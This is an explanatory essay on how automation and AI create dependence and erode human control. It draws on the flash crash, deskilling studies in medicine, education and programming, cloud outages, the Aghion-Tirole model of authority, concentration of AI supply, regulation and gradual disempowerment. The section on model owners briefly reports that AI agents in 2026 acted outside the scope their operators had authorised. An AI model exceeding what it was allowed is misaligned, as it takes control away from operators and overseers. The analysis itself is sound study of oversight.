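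Batch auctions would remove most of the reward for speed without returning decisions to people, because a tenth of a second between auctions is too short for a human to decide. Giving people enough time would require intervals of minutes, which would delay investors who need to trade at once. Exchanges also have little reason to end the race voluntarily, because they earn money from fast data feeds and from renting space for traders' computers next to their own.

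### The flash crash and trading halts

On 6 May 2010, US markets crashed too fast for most people to follow. The main share indices, already down more than 4 per cent, fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and then rebounded almost as quickly, according to *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a joint report by the SEC and another US regulator.

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, uses records of individual trades to study the E-mini market, where regulators thought the crash had begun. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Each minute the program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The company could instead have managed the sale by hand or passed it to a broker, as WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* points out.

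Trading volume was a poor guide to how much the market could absorb. High-frequency traders began passing contracts back and forth. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the regulators' finding that these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but added only about 200 to their holdings. These trades raised the volume that the selling program used to set its target but brought in almost no new demand.

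By 2:45:28 p.m., orders to buy the E-mini had shrunk to less than 1 per cent of their level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange then halted trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders during the halt, which ended with an auction. Prices then stabilised and soon began to recover.

Some individual shares and funds kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent above or below those at 2:40.

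Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. Programs can therefore take part in a crash without malfunctioning. The firms that usually bought and resold contracts within the day never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. Human traders with equally little capital might also have failed to stop the fall, and markets crashed long before traders used computers.

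The selling program also followed a simple rule that people had chosen, so it was ordinary automation. The sale went on for 13 minutes before the halt, so someone could have noticed the falling price and stopped it. People were too slow only in the last few seconds, when a fixed rule halted trading without machine intelligence.

The causes took much longer to establish. Encyclopedia.pub reports that in April 2015 US prosecutors charged the trader Navinder Singh Sarao with 22 crimes, including fraud and market manipulation. Just before the crash he had placed thousands of E-mini orders that he planned to cancel, making it look as if more people wanted to sell.

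A trading halt works best if it covers every venue where the same asset trades. All E-mini trading took place on one exchange, but US shares trade on many. Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010) discusses the possibility that a slowdown on the New York Stock Exchange alone made the crash worse, because orders could go elsewhere. Market-wide rules introduced after 2010 did not completely solve the problem. In another flash crash, on 24 August 2015, the prices of many funds moved far from the value of the shares they held.

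### Harari's forecast and the regulators' warnings

The historian Yuval Noah Harari expects that people will no longer understand finance at all. In an August 2026 interview with The Economist, quoted by Mint, he said that in ten years people will likely be in the same position as cows and chickens, which don't know that the financial system controlling their lives exists. cnyes' *尤瓦爾· 赫拉利:我們正在主動把鑰匙交給AI* (2026) adds that Harari sees this as the result of a race that people can still stop.

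Harari's reasoning is close to the great transition hypothesis. He argues that finance is already too complex for most people, so they will let AI make more financial decisions. AI will then create even more complex financial products, and in a crash, baffled policymakers may have to do whatever AI recommends.

But specialists run finance today, so Harari's forecast would require them to lose their understanding too. The flash crash gives some support to the idea that they could. Regulators took almost five months to publish their full report, and the charges against Sarao came years later. But stopping the fall in the E-mini did not require policymakers to understand the crash or obey a machine. Nor does it take AI to create products that few people understand, as the mortgage securities that banks sold before the 2008 financial crisis show.

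Harari also describes the rise of cryptocurrency as a sign that people trust algorithms over human monetary policy. But Bitcoin's supply follows fixed rules that people wrote, so this is trust in ordinary automation. Its users preferred a rule they could inspect to a central bank's judgement, which is almost the opposite of trusting a machine they can't understand.

Financial authorities have reported much more limited use of AI but share some of the same worries. In a survey published in November 2024 by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, British financial firms classed only 2 per cent of their AI applications as making fully autonomous decisions. The survey predates the much more capable AI agents of 2026. In April 2025 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms with similar AI models might take similar positions and make a market shock worse. In October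 2025 the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, found that many of its members were only beginning to monitor how firms use AI.

### Where the pressure is weaker

Competition favours removing a person only if the delay she causes costs more than the mistakes she prevents would. Suppose the hour a loan officer spends on each application costs the lender €100 in wages and lost business, while a bad loan costs it €20,000. Keeping her is profitable if she prevents more than one bad loan in every 200 applications. If the software improves until she prevents only one in 1,000, replacing her becomes profitable. She would then be worth keeping only if a bad loan cost more than €100,000.

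A firm can also lose out to competitors by moving too fast. In August 2012, faulty trading software cost the American firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in about 45 minutes, and a rival took it over within a year. But rare losses do little to deter firms. A firm that drops a safeguard may make higher profits for ten years before it suffers a disaster, and by then its more careful competitors may have gone out of business.

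The damage can also spread beyond the firm that took the risk. Jones points out that weak links may slow the benefits of AI but speed up its dangers, because breaking one link can disrupt the whole chain. His example is a criminal who uses AI to attack the financial system. A bank that removes a human check bears only part of the losses from such an attack, so it may remove the check even when keeping it would be better for society.

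Liability can make a firm bear more of these costs. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Liability gives firms a reason to check what their machines do, but only if victims can show who harmed them and the firm can afford to pay. Even then, a firm can use better software or insurance instead of human checks if that costs less.

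Regulation can remove the competitive disadvantage of keeping people in charge of decisions, because it binds rivals too. European data protection law, for example, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, with some exceptions. Growiec and Prettner object that restraint in one country would fail if others didn't join in. This objection is strong for AI developers and armed forces, which compete across borders, but it applies less to hospitals and lenders, which have to follow the law of the country where they serve their customers.

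Some customers will pay more to deal with a person, which makes the slow human step part of what the firm sells. But they may not care who makes the decisions behind that person's work. A family may insist that a human nurse look after a grandmother with dementia, while software decides how many nurses the care home hires, which shifts they work and what the family pays.

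## How delegation turns into dependence

Competition can push a firm to replace people with machines, but the firm doesn't depend on the machines as long as it could bring the people back. A lender that dismissed its loan officers last month could probably rehire them. In ten years, some will have retired, the rest will be out of practice, and the lender may receive far more applications than they ever handled.

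A simple test for dependence is to ask who could do the work if the machine were withdrawn tomorrow, how well, how soon and at what cost. Suppose the online shop from the pricing example loses €5,000 for every day without sensible prices. In the first year, its staff can return to the old price list in two days, so the shop would lose €10,000. Five years later, it needs 120 days to hire and train new staff, so it would lose €600,000. If it has €300,000 in reserve, it would run out of money after 60 days.

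The staff can pass this withdrawal test with a method that is worse than the machine's and different from their old one. If adding a fixed markup to every cost would reduce the loss to €2,000 a day, the shop could get through the 120 days with a loss of €240,000. If it could rent another pricing program within a day, it would depend on pricing software but not on its present supplier.

Organisations become more likely to fail the test as their experts lose skills and newcomers never learn them. The risk also rises when records and procedures depend on the machine, or when the work grows beyond what people could do without it.

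### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why people who supervise a machine tend to lose the ability to do its job. She wrote mainly about automated industrial plants. Designers often regard the human operator as unreliable and automate everything they can. They leave the operator with the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate and the duty to take over when the system fails.

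Taking over from an automated system requires practice, which automation removes. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. Physical skills fade without use, so a once-expert operator who now only watches the plant may perform like a beginner. That operator will also have to take over when something is wrong and running the plant takes more skill than usual.

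Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who must suddenly take over has no time for that.

Watching the machine does not keep an operator ready. Experiments have shown that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens. A company can make operators write down the readings, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge knew of one plant where the operators switched to manual control on the night shift unless managers were present, which gave them some practice.

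The problem grows when the first generation of operators retires. The people who supervised automated plants in 1983 had often run them by hand, and Bainbridge warned against expecting later operators to have the same skills. A plant could therefore pass the withdrawal test for 20 years and then fail it without any change in the machine. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in. But her argument is mostly conceptual, and she doesn't estimate how fast skills fade.

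### How much experts lose

One of the few measurements of dependence comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025), published in a *Lancet* journal, examined four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The centres chose at random which days to switch it on.

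The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the introduction, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent. The confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

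Three months is a short time for doctors with decades of experience to forget how to recognise a growth. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors came to rely on the AI and were less focused without it. If so, their performance might recover quickly once they knew the AI would not return.

The fall may also be partly due to busier doctors or different patients. The total number of colonoscopies at the centres rose from 795 to 1,382, because Poland suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, less than before the centres had any AI. That gap could be due to chance, but a decline in how doctors performed without AI would not by itself explain it.

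*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, to test what happens after AI is withdrawn. The researchers counted patients with at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 millimetres or more. This measure is less well tested than adenoma detection because doctors judge polyp size by eye.

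| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4%, on AI-free days |
| Norway, experienced (polyps of at least 5 mm) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2%, after removal |
| Norway, less experienced (polyps of at least 5 mm) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3%, after removal |

Neither Norwegian group's detection rate changed significantly between the first and last phases. The less experienced doctors seem to have kept part of their gain, but the gain disappears once the analysis accounts for which doctors did the examinations. The three doctors with the lowest detection rates at the start did few examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's average. The group also had on average about 17 months more practice by then, which could hide a loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of roughly five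 percentage points, almost as large as the Polish one.

Both findings can be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may fade after the AI is removed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost clinical skill only in the Polish study. Even there, the doctors could still do the work without AI, so no centre would have had to close, but they did it less well, which may have harmed patients.

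### Skills that newcomers never learn

Beginners have more to lose, because AI can do the exercises that would have taught them. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. Some practised mathematics with a standard ChatGPT interface, some with an AI tutor that gave hints and some with no AI. All then took an exam without AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) reports that access to the standard version raised practice grades by 48 per cent but lowered exam grades by 17 per cent. The tutor also raised practice grades, without a similar drop in exam grades. The experiment covered only a few practice sessions, so it can't show whether pupils would have changed how they used the AI after a bad exam.

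Programmers learning a new tool had similar trouble. In an Anthropic experiment, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly gave some participants an AI assistant while they learned Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. According to InfoQ (2026), the 52 participants were mostly junior engineers who had used Python weekly for at least a year. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group scored 50 per cent on average and the others 67 per cent. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill people need most to supervise AI-written code. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

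Yao reports that participants who asked the assistant for explanations still learned the library, while those who let it write or debug the code scored far lower on the quiz. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious engineers may have learned more either way. The quiz also came straight after a task of about half an hour, so it measured how much people had learned about one library, not whether they had become worse programmers.

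Other experiments found no harm, and some found a benefit. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners who had practised with an AI code generator did as well without it as those who had never used one. A week later they did slightly better, though not significantly. Professors at the University of Minnesota tested law students who used AI early in a project and had to work without it later. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that the benefit of using AI lasted into the later work. Minnesota Law Magazine's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* (2026) cautions that the tasks were more structured than much real legal work and that the long-term effects are uncertain.

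A longer trial with patent lawyers helps explain the mixed results. According to the newsletter The Signal, it involved 133 lawyers at 11 American firms and lasted three months. In a final task without AI, those who had used it during the trial scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than the control group, so the average AI user would have beaten about 63 per cent of the controls. Senior lawyers accounted for the gain. Junior lawyers did no better on average, but more of them did either very well or badly. The researchers think AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced learning for others. According to the trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, the researchers made the AI group twice as large as the control group partly to help Google, the supplier, win users for its product.

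Yao looked for the same split among 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. He could not see who used AI, so he relied on likely signs, such as solving more problems at the first attempt with fewer quick corrections. After ChatGPT's release, users with stronger signs of AI use improved slightly less. An increase of one standard deviation in these signs was associated with gaining about 18 fewer rating points, or 6 per cent of the average gain. Yao found no significant loss among users who had qualified for elite contests that ban AI. The contests may have encouraged these users to keep practising properly, or they may have done so anyway.

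Newcomers also can't learn a job if nobody hires them to do it. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) reports that between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two-fifths of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. AI may not have caused the whole difference, and even if it did, an 11 per cent fall would still leave many future experts. The danger would be much greater if employers almost stopped hiring beginners for a decade, because the shortage could go unnoticed until experienced staff retired.

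In *Can Artificial Intelligence Destroy Future Industry?*, Terziyan, Gryshko and colleagues (2025) make the much stronger claim that people's cognitive skills are already declining as their problems become more complex. They argue that this leaves a choice between restricted AI that can't cope and autonomous AI that makes people unnecessary, which comes close to the great transition hypothesis. Their evidence comes from short experiments and surveys, and they concede that it isn't definitive proof. The surveys find weaker critical thinking among heavy AI users, but people who find critical thinking hard may use AI more. Better evidence is scarce because, as *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains, controlled experiments can measure learning only on a small scale, and large-scale records of AI use don't show whether people are learning.

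### Intellectual debt and missing records

Even well-trained people can't take over from a machine if nobody knows why its decisions worked. The Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain calls this ignorance "intellectual debt", which people take on when they accept answers that work without finding out why. In *Intellectual Debt* (2019), he compared machine learning at its best to a Magic 8-Ball, a toy that gives short answers to any question, except that the machine's answers seem to be consistently right.

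Medicine has long used treatments before anyone could explain how they worked. Chemists made pure aspirin in 1897, but researchers took most of a century to explain how it relieved pain. Patients were right to take it in the meantime. The explanation becomes important when conditions change, because someone who knows why a method works is more likely to see when it will stop working.

A pricing error from 2011 shows how easily people can work out what a simple automated system is doing. The biologist Michael Eisen learned that a seller on Amazon was offering a used book about fly genetics for more than $1.7 million. He watched the price for a few days and found that one seller always charged 0.9983 times its rival's price, while the rival charged 1.27059 times the first seller's. Together, these two rules raised both prices by about 27 per cent in each round of changes. If the imaginary shop's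 program has learned its prices from millions of past sales, there may be no short rules like these to find.

The shop can have a large intellectual debt without being dependent. Even if nobody knows why the program charges €14.90 for a lamp, the staff can still add 30 per cent to the cost and accept a lower profit. They depend on the program only if this simple method no longer earns enough to keep the shop open. The debt makes that harder to judge in advance, because they don't know how much of the profit comes from what only the program has learned.

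Changes in record-keeping can make the return even harder. The old price list might have included notes such as "keep below the shop across the road" or "supplier raises prices in March". The program doesn't need these notes, so the staff stop writing them. Suppliers start sending their data in a format that only the program reads, and new contracts require hourly sales forecasts. Rehiring the old manager would not restore the notes or change the contracts. Tests of individual workers' skills don't detect this kind of dependence, because it lies in the organisation's files and agreements.

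### More work than people could do

A machine can also create dependence simply by doing more work. If a person needs one minute to set a price, 20,000 new prices an hour would keep 333 people busy around the clock. With a 40-hour week, the shop would need about 1,400 employees for this alone, and no training programme would solve that.

But the shop may not need 20,000 prices an hour. One person could review the 500 best-selling products in a little over eight hours and leave the other prices alone for a week. The relevant figure is the smallest amount of work that would keep the shop in business, which may be a tiny fraction of what the machine does. Similarly, the software company whose pull requests outgrew its reviewers could accept fewer changes. Growth in volume makes an organization firmly dependent on machines only where customers, competitors or physical processes make the extra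 work necessary. A power grid with millions of solar panels and batteries, for example, can't reduce its work by serving only some of its customers.

### Outages as natural experiments

Large outages remove technology without warning, so they come close to a real withdrawal test. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike pulled the update after 78 minutes, but many computers could not start, so they could not download the fix. People had to repair them by hand, often one at a time.

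Some airline staff wrote boarding passes on paper, and hospitals postponed treatment that could wait, which kept part of the work going. At Delta Air Lines, however, the software that assigns crews to flights could not keep up with the changes. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put the cost at around $500 million, while other large US airlines recovered sooner. Its planes could still fly and its pilots still knew how to fly them, but Delta had trouble matching crews to planes because it depended on software to keep the records and handle the volume of changes.

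The failure of Amazon's cloud service on 20 October 2025 began with the empty address record and lasted about 15 hours. Amazon's engineers corrected the record in under three hours, but by then a system that manages its rented computers had fallen too far behind to recover by itself. Amazon later said it had no established procedure for this, so the engineers improvised a remedy, which included limiting incoming work and restarting machines. They succeeded in the situation Bainbridge described, where people face a rare fault without instructions. During the failure, some owners of internet-connected beds could not adjust the temperature, a function that does not require a distant data centre.

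Both outages are strong evidence of dependence on information technology but poor evidence of dependence on machine judgement, because a crashed computer stops a simple calendar as completely as an advanced AI. Delta would have been in much the same trouble if its software had followed only fixed rules. A fair test would remove the AI and leave the computers, networks and files working.

Such a test took place on a small scale in a call centre, where Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied more than 5,000 customer-support workers, some of whom had an AI assistant that suggested replies. As Yao notes, during outages of the assistant, workers who had used it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. They had apparently learned from its suggestions. This is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts, but the test was an easy one because the outages were temporary and the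 workers had written to customers themselves throughout.

No comparable study seems to exist of a 2026 outage, when AI agents were doing much more of the work alone. Such a study would need to measure how many tasks people finished during the outage, how many mistakes they made, how long they took to return to normal, and how many switched to another company's AI. If most switched, they may depend on AI without depending on any one supplier.

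### Tools that nobody can rebuild

People have long relied on things they could not make. In 1958 the American writer Leonard Read observed that no single person knows how to make a pencil, because it takes loggers, miners, chemists and many others. A modern city would fail the withdrawal test for electricity within days. If people have lived with such dependence for more than a century and still make their own decisions, dependence on AI may be just one more case.

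The pencil comparison works well for many uses of AI. A writer who can't make a pencil still decides what to write and can tell at once if the pencil breaks, and specialists know how to make another. Even when a tool takes over mental work, people can remain skilled. Yao cites research in which training with chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year. But chess players still practise for themselves because contests forbid computer help.

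Dependence on AI would differ from dependence on electricity if people handed over their judgement and lost the ability to tell good decisions from bad ones. A power station supplies a bank with electricity but doesn't choose who gets a loan. If a machine made that choice and no one at the bank could assess applicants, the bank couldn't do the work without the machine and might not notice its bad decisions. The dependence would be greater still if no specialist anywhere could assess applicants, or if engineers couldn't repair the AI without its help. The studies of doctors, programmers and lawyers don't come close to showing this, because they found lower or uneven performance among people who could still do much of the work.

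### Keeping a way back

Bainbridge's simplest remedy was to let operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift. If that is impractical, they should practise on a simulator. She warned that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training should teach general ways to solve problems instead of a fixed response to each fault. Where a plant can stop safely and cheaply, it should shut down automatically. People can't serve as a backup for failures that unfold within seconds. Bainbridge concluded that engineers should not build the plant if they can't build a reliable automatic response to such failures and the possible damage is unacceptable.

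Research on pilots suggests that drills covering only manual skills may miss the skills that fade most. In 2014 the psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with some of the automation switched off. The pilots' hand-flying was mostly still good, even though many had practised little. They had more trouble keeping track of the plane's position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. The study was too small to show how often pilots need to practise.

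Learners need different protection. Bastani's results support tools that give hints but let pupils find the answer themselves. Regular exams without AI can at least show who has learned to do the work, and they may encourage people to practise. Neither is expensive, but both make AI less convenient, and an employer who wants today's work done may prefer a tool that just gives the answer.

Manual fallback has worked under pressure. In March 2019 criminals attacked the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Hydro refused to pay. Many plants kept running with manual controls and paper, reportedly with help from retired employees who remembered the old methods, while others had to stop. The attack still cost about $70 million. Many plants could run without their usual computer systems partly because some staff had worked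 at Hydro before computers ran everything, and fewer companies will have such staff each year.

Technology companies also rehearse failures. Netflix began using a program that randomly shuts down the company's servers, so that engineers have to design around such losses. When Amazon restarted many of its cloud computers in September 2014, the restart affected 218 of Netflix's more than 2,700 database servers, and 22 did not come back. Netflix's systems replaced them and viewers noticed nothing. This is good evidence that rehearsal works, but the backup was another machine, and a company that wants people as its backup has to rehearse with people.

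A second supplier protects against the failure of the first. If each of two AI services is unavailable for 1 per cent of the time, or 88 hours a year, and their failures are unrelated, both will be down at the same time for less than an hour a year. The benefit shrinks if both rent computers from the same cloud company. Having two suppliers does not help staff keep their skills, since they get no practice when one service replaces another.

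All of these measures cost money even in years when nothing goes wrong. Suppose the online shop prices its main products by hand for one day every three months, at €2,000 a time, which cuts the time it needs to take over from 120 days to ten. At a loss of €5,000 a day, that would save €550,000 if it ever lost the program. The drills cost €8,000 a year, so they are worth the money if the shop is likely to lose the program more than about once in 70 years. But a rival that skips them saves €8,000 every year and will usually not lose its own program.

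## Who controls the systems people depend on

When the imaginary shop's pricing staff left, the manager kept the right to reject any price. But she now knows less about prices, and rejecting one is harder for her, so in practice the program sets most of them. Economists described this kind of shift inside companies long before modern AI.

### Why the right to decide may not be enough

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its model, a principal has formal authority, and a subordinate looks into possible projects and recommends one. If the principal has found out what each project is worth, she picks the one she likes best, whatever the subordinate recommends. If she has found out nothing, she can still refuse his proposal, but she does better to approve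 it.

Leaving aside the cost of her own inquiries, the principal can expect to earn

EB + (1 − E)eαB

E is the chance that the superior is informed, and e is the chance that her subordinate is. B is the profit from her favourite project, and α is the share of that profit she can expect from his favourite project.

Suppose the shop's program sends the manager 1,000 price proposals a day and she has time to check one in ten, so E is 0.1. The program always has a proposal, so e is 1. The right price for a product earns the shop €10 and a wrong one earns nothing. The program is right 80 per cent of the time, so α is 0.8. If the manager corrects the mistakes she finds and approves the other 900 proposals unseen, the shop earns 1,000 × (1 + 7.2) = €8,200 a day. If she refuses everything she can't check, the shop earns €1,000.

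Even if the program were much worse, and right only one time in five, the shop would still earn €2,800 by approving the unchecked proposals. The manager could therefore sensibly approve them while knowing that most were wrong.

Her record would also look reassuring. With the better program, she rejects 20 of the 100 proposals she checks and approves 180 equally bad ones without checking them. An auditor would see that she overruled the program in 2 per cent of cases and might not guess that it is wrong in 20 per cent.

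As the program improves, she has less reason to check it. One more check is worth (1 − eα)B on average, which is €2 if the program is right 80 per cent of the time and 10 cents if it is right 99 per cent of the time. If a check takes 50 cents' worth of her time, she should make as many as she can in the first case and none in the second, where she gives up effective control because the program works well. Aghion and Tirole show that overload and urgency have a similar effect, because a principal with too many subordinates or too little time approves more proposals without checking them.

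Dependence affects control by changing how much it costs to reverse a decision. Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement in which a subordinate acts without approval and the principal can stop him later at a cost. She steps in only if his mistake would cost her more than stopping him. If correcting a price costs the shop €3, the manager will correct every mistake she finds that would lose the shop €10. If a correction costs €15 because the trained staff have left, she will correct none of them.

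The case for approving unseen proposals is much weaker if mistakes do damage. If a wrong price loses €50 instead of earning nothing, each unseen approval yields 0.8 × €10 − 0.2 × €50 = −€2 on average, and the manager should refuse all 900. Aghion and Tirole add that a principal who knows nothing can sometimes use her veto to get information, by withholding approval until the subordinate proves his project isn't one of the harmful ones. A hospital that can't judge a diagnostic program may likewise demand test results from its maker. But this works only if the hospital can manage without the program, so dependence weakens its power to refuse.

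In this model, a human subordinate who expects his boss to overrule him puts less work into finding good projects, so a company may gain by giving him the formal right to decide. The prospect of being overruled doesn't make a program search less, so companies have less reason to give machines that right. People may therefore keep it long after they have stopped using it.

The gap between formal and effective control is also much older than AI. Aghion and Tirole mention shareholders with little control over their board, and top executives who approve their divisions' projects with little scrutiny. When the shop's manager loses effective control, the company that built the program may gain it, rather than the program itself.

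### The owners

Grinin and colleagues believe that no machine is, or ever will be, an independent actor. They argue that the people who control AI are not under public control. In their view, society should worry less about the technology than about its "customers", the political and financial elites who pay for it and use it.

The supply of AI is concentrated. Jedlička (2026) writes in *Why do we need social singularity?* that seven American technology companies and a handful of others control leading AI research, with banks, investors and government agencies behind them. The concentration is greatest in hardware. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and by common estimates the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, took in $89 billion from data centres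 in the three months to 26 July 2026, according to Fortune. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026. Synergy Research Group estimates that Amazon, Microsoft and Google received more than 60 per cent of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025.

A supplier can use this position against a customer. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models with only a few days' notice. Windsurf makes coding tools, and Anthropic's rival OpenAI was reportedly about to buy it at the time. Windsurf found other ways to offer some of the Claude models, promoted a Google model and stayed in business.

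The cost of leaving limits what a supplier can demand. If the shop could switch to an equally good pricing program for a one-off €40,000, its current supplier could charge about that much extra in total before the shop would gain by switching. The limit disappears if every supplier raises its prices, or if nobody else offers a program that is good enough.

Customers can also depend less on a developer by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because the developer can't take back a copy they have already downloaded. These models are weaker than the best closed ones, but not drastically. On a widely used index from the firm Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's best model scored 58 in late September 2026, and the Chinese company Xiaomi claims 46.3 for its best open-weight model. But customers still have to buy or rent the chips to run open-weight models.

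A company can control the supply of a model without controlling everything the model does. If its model makes millions of decisions a day, the company faces a worse version of the problem faced by the manager with 1,000 prices. In 2026, AI agents of several laboratories acted outside the scope their operators had authorised, although the laboratories kept some control because they could still shut the agents down. Grinin and colleagues allow for this kind of problem. They claim only that managers control a technology in its main intended use, and they admit that nobody works out all its other effects.

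### Governments

Governments can overrule the owners. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents, test models and require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Models that were already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

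Like the shop's manager, the Commission can act only on what it knows. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the duty to report incidents has important gaps. Its main example is a 2026 incident involving OpenAI, and it mentions two others from May and June. It recommends that regulators interpret the law in light of its purpose, so that similar incidents don't go unreported. The law lets the EU share what it learns with American regulators, which may help the United States too, but only if companies report incidents.

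The United States has mostly relied on promises from AI companies. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed a voluntary accord at the White House with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press and Forbes report that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. No court can enforce the accord, although Trump called it "morally binding". The day after the signing, a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters that the agency had been investigating several AI companies for weeks. On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

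An American auditor working under the accord may learn of incidents that the EU doesn't hear about, but it can't punish companies, as the EU can under its law. Even so, the auditor could shift effective control towards the public if companies gave it full access and let it publish what it found, because customers, investors and courts could act on the findings.

Governments may also not want to use their powers. Jedlička notes that the American government regards its AI industry as critical to the country's technological lead and military dominance, and that China spends heavily on AI partly for military reasons. On the day of the accord, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. A state can depend on its suppliers, as a firm can, and it will hesitate to close a company whose models its armed forces use.

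Grinin and colleagues worry about the opposite, that states will control AI too well. They cite a Chinese plan to ban generative AI (AI that produces text, images and similar content) if more than 5 per cent of its training data is "illegal and harmful", a category that includes whatever China's internet censors block. The plan suggests that a government can shape what AI tells people, but in doing so it controls its citizens as much as the machines.

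### Nobody

Owners and governments could keep all their powers and still be unable to change where the economy is heading. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this could happen even if AI improves slowly and no machine tries to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the reasons why economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well today. One is that people steer these systems on purpose, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The reason they consider more important is that the systems depend on people. In the United States, household spending makes up about 70 per cent of national output, and about 60 per cent of output pays for labour. A firm has to offer wages that attract workers and goods that those workers want. A state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even a dictator must keep enough people willing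 to cooperate.

If machines do the work, firms and states need people less. Firms pay less in wages, so workers have less to spend and firms have less reason to make what workers want. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. It also becomes harder for people to steer these systems deliberately, because a strike achieves little if the employer can replace the strikers with software.

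Kulveit and colleagues expect trouble in one system to spread to the others. If voters ask the state to protect human jobs, for instance, companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the profit on lobbying and on winning over public opinion. Weaker rules then make those companies richer still. They conclude that making each AI system do what its designers intend isn't enough, because the harm comes from the incentives around the systems.

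People could lose influence while they get richer. Suppose all income goes to people at first, and then their income doubles while the economy grows twentyfold. Their share of income falls to 10 per cent, and most production serves someone or something else. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In the worse case, which they call absolute disempowerment, machines bid up the price of land and energy until people struggle to afford food.

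Oil states offer a rough test of the claim about taxes, because their governments can also live on something other than their citizens' work. In 2001 Michael Ross found that countries with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011, using data that followed countries over long periods. Norway became rich from oil and stayed a democracy, but it already had strong democratic institutions. If Norway is a guide, a country might preserve its citizens' influence by securing their rights and their share of the income before it stops needing their work.

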